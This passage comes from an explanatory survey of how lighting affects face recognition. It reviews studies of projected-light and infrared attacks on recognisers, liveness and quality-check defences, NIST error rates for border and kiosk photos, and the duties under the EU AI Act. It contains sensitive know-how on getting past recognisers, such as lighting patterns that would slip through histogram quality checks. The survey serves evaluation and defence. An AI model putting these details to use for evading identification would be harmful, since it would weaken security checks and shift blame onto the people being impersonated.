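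Suppose an attacker wants two neighbouring spots on a cheek to differ in brightness by 0.20 in the picture. If the skin's albedo is 0.5, the projected light has to differ by 0.40. If blur sends a third of each spot's light to the other, the difference in light shrinks to 0.13, and the difference in the picture to 0.067. If the camera also halves its exposure because the room is bright, 0.033 remains, a sixth of what the attacker planned. Two broad patches would lose far less contrast to blur, because it only affects their edges.

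Movement also weakens these attacks, because a pattern that fits the face in one position slides across the skin when the head turns. Han and colleagues note that earlier projector attacks depended on a single viewpoint. The usual remedy is to search for a pattern that works on average over many shifts, turns and sizes of the face. Such a pattern tolerates movement but is somewhat less effective at the ideal position.

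Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, measured the loss for impersonation with a small portable projector. They used five real people and five stand-ins: a plastic head, a plaster head, two resin masks and a silicone mask. They computed each pattern on one of three open recognisers and tested it on all three, which gave one white-box test and two transfer tests per pattern. The table gives the five real people's average similarity to the target, first in the digital picture and then in a photograph of the projected pattern.

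| Recogniser used to compute the pattern | Score from ArcFace | Score from MobileFace | Score from FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.77 → 0.71 |
| MobileFace | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| FaceNet | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.88 → 0.68 |
| Threshold | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Projection lowered the score by 14% on average across all subjects. In the robotic-arm test, a real lamp achieved only 30% of the drop computed for it. A projector can reproduce most of the computed lighting, but a single bulb can't.

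The white-box scores in the table fall by about 0.17 on average and the transfer scores by only about 0.07. A likely reason is that blur removes the pattern's fine detail, which exploits one network's quirks, but leaves the coarser part, which works on every network.

The coarse part of the pattern may look like the target. Jiang and colleagues start their search from a grey copy of the target's photograph, so the projection could be as much a disguise as an adversarial example. Projecting the unmodified photograph would have distinguished the two, but they don't report that test.

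They report a success rate of nearly 100%, but they kept the best of three photographs of each subject and used the thresholds that give the highest accuracy on LFW. A system set for an FMR of one in 10,000 or less would normally use a higher threshold. They also adapted the patterns to the projector's coarse resolution and limited colours. On one plastic head, these adaptations raised ArcFace's score from 0.69 to between 0.71 and 0.74, but the score was already far above the threshold without them.

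Finally, they sent ten of the photographs to three commercial services, which returned average confidence scores of 70.2%, 80.7% and 45.8%. These are not success rates, and the paper doesn't report how many of the ten would have passed at the services' recommended settings.

*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) models more of the physical process between projector and camera when it searches for a pattern. It calculates the colour that the camera should receive, using the spectra of the projector and daylight and the share of each wavelength that skin reflects. A neural network then imitates the camera's internal processing, such as contrast adjustment, colour correction and noise removal. The search can favour patterns that still work after both steps. The attacker needs only a portable projector and can switch between targets without making a new mask.

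The skin component uses a reflectance curve for Asian skin. In the simple matte model, albedo multiplies room light and projected light alike, so a darker face keeps the same relative contrast. But skin tones also differ in how much red, green and blue they reflect, so the computed colours would be less accurate for other groups. In the supplementary material for *ProjAttacker*, Liu and colleagues conclude from 50 physical tests that errors in aligning the pattern with the face are negligible. They also asked 30 people to compare their attack with two earlier ones on stealth, practicality and appearance.

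### Liveness checks and other defences

Liveness detection was developed mainly to catch photographs, screens and masks. *A-Live* (2026), which proposes a new check based on tiny muscle movements, lists existing methods: networks trained to spot fakes, analysis of how the face reflects light, depth measurement, and physiological signals such as blood flow. Some systems also ask the user to blink or turn their head.

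A projection attack uses a live person, who has a pulse and can blink and turn on request. Liu and colleagues also argue that projected light leaves the face uncovered, while masks often fail liveness checks because they cover it. But masks don't always fail. *Face De-Identification* reports that attackers wearing 3D-printed textures got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems.

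There is much less evidence on how well liveness checks work against projected light. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that checks designed for static fakes would be inadequate, but they did not test any. Jiang and colleagues did not include a liveness check either. Their results show that one is needed, because the projected patterns scored about as well on the plaster head, plastic head and masks (0.58 on average) as on living people (0.56).

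A device that controls its own light has a promising defence in principle. It can take one picture with the light on and one with it off, then subtract the second from the first to cancel both the room light and the projected pattern. Suppose a cheek of albedo 0.6 receives 0.3 units of light from the room, 0.4 from an attacker's projector and 0.2 from the device. Its brightness is 0.54 in the first picture and 0.42 in the second. The difference, 0.12, is the albedo times the device's own light.

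The subtraction works poorly if the face moves between the pictures, if the pattern has saturated the sensor or if sunlight is much brighter than the device's light. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested their patterns against such a check, so its benefit against real projection attacks remains unmeasured.

Depth sensing also helps, because a pattern that makes one person's photograph resemble another's does not change the shape of the head. A system that also compares shape would still measure the attacker's own face. Li and colleagues showed that structured-light depth can be falsified too, but they attacked only the 3D recogniser. Attacking a colour camera and a depth scanner at the same time would be harder, and they did not attempt it.

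Infrared cameras with their own lamp largely ignore visible light, including light from an ordinary projector. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes near-infrared recognition as more resistant to changes in illumination but finds that the networks are still vulnerable to adversarial attack. Light from an infrared emitter would also reach these cameras directly.

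One defence is to block infrared light at the lens of an ordinary camera. Zhou and colleagues consider this impractical because surveillance cameras need infrared to see at night and filters add cost. Every laptop and phone camera they tried registered infrared. They suggest instead that software check images for the purple spots infrared light leaves before attempting recognition. Their software could locate the spots, but they did not measure how many attacks such a check would catch or how many ordinary pictures it would reject.

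The success rates of these attacks can't be ranked because the studies handled thresholds differently. Nguyen et al. set theirs by a fixed FMR, Zhou et al. and Jiang et al. used thresholds tuned on LFW, and Li et al. used none. *Face De-Identification* calls for shared tests that include video from several angles, combined colour, infrared and depth sensors, and liveness checks under varied room light. It also calls for tests of how long wearable emitters can run before their batteries or heat become a problem.

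### Evading recognition as privacy protection

The survey treats projected light as a way to protect privacy and regards the recogniser as the adversary, whereas Nguyen and colleagues describe the dodger as a person on a police blacklist who wants to cross a border. The use of light for privacy predates the attack papers. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2012 device by Yamada, Goshi and Echizen that shone infrared light into cameras to prevent unwanted face recognition.

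According to the survey, the main advantage of projecting light onto the face is that it prevents an identifiable picture from being captured at all. Software that blurs or alters a picture after capture requires people to trust whoever holds the original. Only dodging meets the survey's definition of privacy protection, which requires that the altered face match neither the user nor anyone else. Impersonation doesn't qualify because the person whose face is imitated could be blamed for the user's actions.

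Projected light is also a poor everyday tool for privacy. The survey lists suspicion and possible legal trouble among the social drawbacks of a conspicuous pattern, and infrared light strong enough to work may harm the skin and eyes. Avoiding recognition in the street is also technically harder than impersonating someone at a gate, which takes one good image, because the person has to escape a match in nearly every frame, on cameras and recognisers they know nothing about. The infrared dodging test came closest to this situation, but it involved only one person in front of one camera for five seconds.

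## Lighting at border kiosks and police cameras

Most people at a border camera want it to recognise them, and nobody has chosen the lighting to cause errors. Operators have the most control over lighting in police mugshot rooms, less at desks where an officer points a webcam at a traveller, less again at unattended kiosks, and least with cameras above a street. Errors rise in the same order, but pose, distance and cropping also get worse, and published tests seldom separate their effects from those of lighting.

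### Error rates on mugshots, border photos and kiosk photos

NIST's current test is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which replaced its Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2023. Developers submit software, and NIST runs it on photographs they never see. The table gives the lowest and median FNMR across 451 developers, with one algorithm each, as Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* listed them on 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and takes part in the test, but the figures come from NIST's results.

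| Photographs compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

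The mugshot and kiosk rows use the same FMR, so they are the easiest to compare. The best algorithm wrongly rejects 2 of every 1,000 genuine pairs of mugshots and 33 of every 1,000 pairs that include a kiosk photo, about 17 times as many. The median algorithm rejects 4 and 132, respectively. The border rows use an FMR ten times stricter, which raises their FNMR, but the best algorithms still do about as well there as on mugshots.

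Accuracy depends heavily on the stored photograph. When a border photo is compared with a visa photo, which is generally of high quality, the median algorithm misses 0.78% of genuine pairs. Replacing the visa photo with a second border photo raises that rate to 4.70%, about six times as high. The best algorithm's rate only doubles.

The choice of both software and camera therefore matters. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID ranked 112th on border photos in the March 2026 results, with an FNMR of 1.08%. That is far below the median of 4.70% in the table, but about four times the lowest rate.

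Recognition of kiosk photos has improved slowly. In March 2023 the lowest FNMR was 0.21% on mugshots, 0.32% on border photos and 3.94% on kiosk photos. Over the next three and a half years, newer software reduced the lowest kiosk FNMR by about 15%. The true gain is probably somewhat larger, because the 2023 kiosk test included impostor pairs of opposite sex, which are easier to tell apart. Still, the remaining errors may come mostly from photos that don't show enough of the right face.

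### What else differs between the photographs

The sets of photographs differ in much more than light. The summary below follows Neurotechnology's descriptions.

| Set | Who takes the photograph | Average distance between the eyes | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | Police, in a controlled setting | 113 pixels | Few |
| Visa photos | Various; some are copies of paper prints | 69 pixels | Few |
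| Border photos | An operator with a webcam, in a hurry | 38 pixels | Turned or tilted heads, cropped faces, distortion at close range, strong light behind the face |
| Kiosk photos | A machine, with nobody supervising | – | Heads tilted down, cropped faces, other people in the background |

Other people in the background can cause a false non-match, however good the traveller's own picture is. If the software picks the face of someone waiting in the queue, it compares that person with the stored photograph and correctly finds that they differ, but the test counts the result as a false non-match.

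NIST measures the effect of turned heads separately, in the third row of the results. When the head angle differs by at least 45 degrees between the two photos, the median algorithm's FNMR is five times as high and the best algorithm's is 1.7 times as high. The results have no similar row for pairs with very different lighting, so they don't show how much of the kiosk error is due to lighting.

Cooperation does not guarantee a good picture either. In the March 2023 results, at the same false match rate, the best algorithm missed 3.94% of genuine pairs in kiosk photos, whose subjects had tried to face the camera, and 2.93% in press-style photos, whose subjects had not. A press photographer chooses the moment, the angle and often the light, while a kiosk's fixed camera records whatever is in front of it.

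Lighting is a known problem in both the border and kiosk photo sets. Neurotechnology notes that strong background light sometimes leaves faces in border photos under-exposed. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) lists illumination, along with pose and background clutter, as something that varies between kiosk photos.

Bright light behind a face can cause a camera's automatic exposure to darken the face in the image. Suppose the face fills half the frame, the wall behind it is equally bright, and the camera is set to an average brightness of 0.4. The face is then recorded at 0.4. If the wall is replaced by a window nine times as bright as the face, the camera keeps the average at 0.4 by recording the window at 0.72 and the face at 0.08, a fifth of its former brightness, even though the light falling on the traveller has not changed. A camera that finds the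 face first and sets the exposure for it alone would avoid this, but the window would look washed out. International standards bodies are working on specifications for such "face-aware" cameras, according to NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*.

An agency could isolate the effect of light by photographing the same travellers twice at the same kiosk, once with a lamp beside the screen on and once with it off. Pose, distance and camera would stay nearly the same, so the change in FNMR would be mostly due to the light.

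### Eleven cameras and one recogniser

The US Department of Homeland Security came closer to isolating the camera's effect in 2018, when it invited companies to bring automatic face cameras to a controlled test. Eleven commercial systems each photographed a varied group of 363 volunteers. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) analysed the results in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*. They scored all the pictures with a single leading commercial recogniser, so differences between the systems came from how they captured the face.

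Cook and colleagues also estimated how much light each volunteer's skin reflected. Volunteers with darker skin took longer to get through and had lower genuine scores, and skin reflectance predicted both better than self-reported race. The effect on scores varied by system and almost disappeared for the most accurate one. A camera that exposes dark skin well can apparently remove most of a difference that might otherwise be blamed on the recogniser.

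The result concerns average scores rather than errors, and the lower scores of darker-skinned people would have caused few extra rejections if nearly all the volunteers scored far above the threshold. The test also took place under controlled light, so it does not show how well the eleven systems would have worked with a window behind the traveller.

### Cameras in the street and searches by police

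Travellers at a border gate can move closer to the camera or look up, but people walking past a police camera don't. In dim light, a police camera has to either keep its shutter open longer, which blurs anyone who is moving, or amplify a weak signal, which adds grain.

A person crossing the camera's view at 1.4 metres per second moves 28 millimetres during a 1/50-second exposure, nearly half the distance between their eyes. If the eyes are 38 pixels apart in the image, the blur is about 17 pixels wide. A 1/500-second exposure cuts the blur to 1.7 pixels but collects a tenth of the light. Kang and colleagues' tests of AdaFace showed that the resulting noise is a more serious problem than the darkness itself.

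When researchers at Cardiff University evaluated South Wales Police's early use of live face recognition in 2018, they reported that it worked less well in low light, among other conditions. The UK's National Physical Laboratory later tested the live system used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, and reported in 2023 that it picked out 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past, at a threshold of 0.6. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it raised a false alarm for about one passer-by in 6,000. That corresponds to an FMR of roughly one in 60 million per comparison, far stricter than at a border gate. The laboratory mainly set out to compare results between sexes and ethnic groups, and the 11% miss rate combines the effects of light with those of crowds, turned heads and hats.

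Recent software handles ordinary shadows well. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, Grother (2026) describes adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching it with ten current algorithms. A 2003 photograph of him with a shadow on it returned the portrait in first place with a high score, as did one taken with his head turned 90 degrees. He tested only his own face and doesn't say how deep the shadow was. The experiment is still a useful correction to older laboratory results, in which a strong shadow alone could make a network fail when searching among 38 people.

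Grother describes recognition as reliable within a "capture envelope", meaning limits on pose, light, expression, resolution, blur and other image properties. He lists very poor image quality among the main causes of the remaining errors, along with long-term ageing, childhood and injury. Outside these limits, both misses and false matches can increase. A face of 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a stranger, and turning the head raises both the FNMR and the FMR. He does not report the same measurement for light, but the mugshots in which both faces were badly exposed showed a similar rise in false matches.

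How police use a poor score depends on the kind of search. In automatic identification, the system reports only candidates above a threshold, so a badly lit picture may return no candidates. In an investigation, the operator usually sets the threshold to zero and receives a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores. Grother points out that the false alarm rate of such a search is 100%, because it returns a list even when the person is not in the database. If darkness has lowered the right person's score, the list fills up with strangers but looks much like any other list.

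One compromise is to lower the threshold when a search returns nothing. In Grother's illustration, which he labels with the name of the search company Clearview AI, a threshold of 45 returns no candidates and a second search at 42 returns two, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The lower threshold may recover a true match that scored low because of poor light. It also admits strangers whom the first threshold excluded, so its candidates deserve less trust than any the first search might have returned.

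Human reviewers are supposed to catch the false candidates. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, particularly when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. His slides include Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches. Both cases show that a weak lead from a poor picture can get past reviewers, though neither shows that lighting was to blame.

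### How a quality check works

A system can reject a bad picture before comparing it with anything. Engineers call this quality gating, and at a kiosk it runs in a loop:

1. The camera takes a picture and the software finds the face.
2. The software marks which pixels belong to the face and leaves out the background.
3. It measures properties such as head pose, sharpness and exposure.
4. It compares each measurement with a limit that the operator has set.
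5. If one falls outside its limit, the kiosk tells the traveller what to change, or adjusts its own lamp or exposure, and takes another picture.
6. After several failures, it passes the traveller to an officer.

The last two steps matter most for light. A traveller can close their mouth when told to but cannot control the light from a window, so a second photograph will fail in the same way unless the kiosk can change something itself.

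The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines quality measurements for face photographs. Its checks derive partly from the photograph rules for the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records travellers at the Schengen border. Yang names the program OFIQ as the standard's reference implementation, which shows how to calculate each measurement.

Under-exposure is the share of face pixels that are nearly black, and over-exposure is the share that are nearly white. In good light, a face that covers 10,000 pixels might have 300 nearly black ones, in the nostrils, pupils and eyebrows, a share of 3%. If the light drops until 4,000 are nearly black, the share is 40%, and a system with a 10% limit would reject the picture.

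To detect uneven light, the standard measures how much the brightness histograms of the left and right sides of the face overlap. Suppose 20% of the pixels on the left are dark, 50% medium and 30% bright, while on the right 60% are dark, 30% medium and 10% bright. The overlap is the sum of the smaller shares at each level, 20 + 30 + 10 = 60%. Two identical sides give 100%, and hard light from one side brings the overlap close to 0%.

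Counting nearly black pixels misses some of the dark faces that caused problems in the mugshot study. A face whose skin pixels all lie between levels 60 and 100 contains almost none, but it is much darker than the range of 160 to 205 in which ArcFace separated people best. Raising the cut-off would catch such faces, but it would also reject more well-lit photographs of people with dark skin.

NIST notes that a quality check can reject a good picture, which wastes time, or accept a bad one, which causes recognition errors later. The second error is particularly harmful when the picture will become the stored reference, because every later comparison depends on it. NIST also suggests averaging quality scores, which can reveal differences between sites and between times of day. If scores at one gate dropped every afternoon, that would be a good reason to check for sunlight there.

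NIST tests whether a quality score predicts recognition errors by discarding the pictures with the lowest scores and recalculating the FNMR for the rest. Yang illustrates this with eight genuine pairs, ranked from the lowest quality score to the highest, of which the recogniser wrongly rejects the first, third and sixth.

| Pairs discarded | FNMR with Yang's quality scores | FNMR with perfect quality scores |
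|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| 1 | 2 of 7 (28.6%) | 2 of 7 (28.6%) |
| 2 | 2 of 6 (33.3%) | 1 of 6 (16.7%) |
| 3 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Discarding the second pair makes the rate worse, because the recogniser would have accepted it despite its poor quality.

For its real tests, NIST sets the threshold so that 15 accurate recognisers together reject 1% of genuine pairs. A perfect quality score would eliminate these rejections by discarding the worst 1% of pictures. NIST discards up to 5% of the border photos and up to 20% of the kiosk photos, which include more very poor pictures. Discarding 20% at a real kiosk would mean asking one traveller in five to try again, so the operator has to weigh longer queues against more errors. NIST found that the scores are better at identifying the very worst pictures than the moderately bad ones.

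### NIST's artificially darkened mugshots

NIST also tests whether software recognises particular defects, including bad exposure. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024) uses 250 images to test for under-exposure and another 250 for over-exposure. The researchers altered mugshots with an image-editing program at five levels of strength, from no change to a strong one. They therefore knew which version of a photograph was darker, which is hard to establish for ordinary pictures.

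They then checked whether the software gave higher defect scores to the more strongly altered pictures. They measured this by rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores always rise with the alteration and 0 if the two are unrelated. The 18 programs tested had correlations between 0.47 and 0.85 for under-exposure and between 0.32 and 0.78 for over-exposure. Programs that did well on one did not necessarily do well on both. A program from the French company Idemia had the highest correlation for under-exposure, 0.85, but only 0.52 for over-exposure.

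An accurate program could still score below 1, because mugshots vary in brightness before anyone alters them. It may rate an unaltered dark photograph as more under-exposed than a bright one that the researchers darkened slightly. Part of the gap between 0.85 and 1 may therefore come from the test itself.

The darkened pictures also differ from under-exposed ones. A real shortage of light shrinks the differences between patches of skin, but Yang and colleagues used the same setting to lower the brightness and raise the contrast. Suppose two patches have a brightness of 0.60 and 0.50. With 0.4 times the light, they drop to 0.24 and 0.20, a difference of 0.04. Stretching the contrast by a factor of 1.3 and then lowering both by 0.32 gives 0.31 and 0.18, a difference of 0.13, which is larger than the original 0.10. The edited pictures also lack the extra noise of photographs taken in a dark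 room. A program that does well on them can detect darkness but may still misjudge how much detail a dark photograph has lost.

The 2024 list of measurements includes background uniformity but not uneven light on the face, so the test did not measure how well the programs detect a lamp shining from the side.

### What the checks would catch of a chosen light

None of these test pictures was lit to mislead a recogniser, so whether the checks would catch such lighting can only be judged by reasoning. They would easily catch some of it. The toy attack left one cheek at a brightness of 0.30 and the other at 0.10, so the face's two histograms would hardly overlap. Harsh settings like ε = 0.8 would turn parts of the face black and fail the under-exposure check.

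Light from below is the worrying case because it did the most harm to ArcFace on relit portraits and lights the left and right sides of the face alike. Suppose the skin has an albedo of 0.5 and a low lamp gives a shading of 0.8 under the chin, 0.25 on the forehead and intermediate values between. The brightness then runs from 0.125 to 0.40, or from about level 32 to level 102 if the levels are proportional to the light. Few pixels are close to black or white, and the left and right histograms match, so the picture would pass all three checks even though the pattern of light and shade is upside down. Comparing the top of the face with the bottom would detect this, but might also reject pictures taken under ordinary ceiling light.

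Small lighting changes would probably pass a histogram check too. A chosen light at ε = 0.2 was enough to raise FaceNet's errors, and a change that small is unlikely to blacken many pixels. A projected pattern could also pass, because it can create a false edge along the nose by changing a small share of the pixels, and a histogram shows how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are.

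An overall quality score that a network learns from recognition failures might do better than checks that only count pixels, but it might also inherit the weaknesses of the recognisers that failed. An attacker with access to the quality software could search only for lights that pass. The checks would still help by reducing the number of lights available to the attacker, and the useful measurement would be the largest recognition error under the lights that remain.

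At a border gate, a person who deliberately spoils the picture gets a second attempt and, if that fails, is sent to an officer. The gate may also run liveness detection. People passing a street camera are not asked to try again, so if its software discards every picture that fails the quality check, anyone who spoils the picture avoids a match. Operators should therefore at least count the faces that the system detected but did not compare.

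### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require developers of some of these systems to deal with both accidental changes in lighting and deliberate lighting attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must declare the systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the systems should be resilient to errors and faults.

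The law covers attacks in a separate paragraph. According to the wording quoted by activeMind.legal, systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. Lighting computed to stop a recogniser from matching a face fits this description well. Accidental backlighting, such as when someone stands with the sun behind them, falls under the general duties of accuracy and robustness.

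These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended Act, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics and migration among the fields they cover.

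The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that identify people at a distance, such as a police camera checking passers-by against a watchlist. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A gate that only compares a traveller with their own passport therefore probably falls outside Article 15, although kiosk photos had the highest error rates in NIST's results.

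Article 15 also sets no maximum error rate and no list of lights to test. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and has the Commission encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on these subjects. Accuracy must be declared, but the figure can depend heavily on the photos used in the test. Neurotechnology's algorithm has an FNMR of 0.22% on mugshots and 3.78% on kiosk photos at the same FMR. Both figures are correct, but a police force buying software for a dim street would learn little from the mugshot figure.
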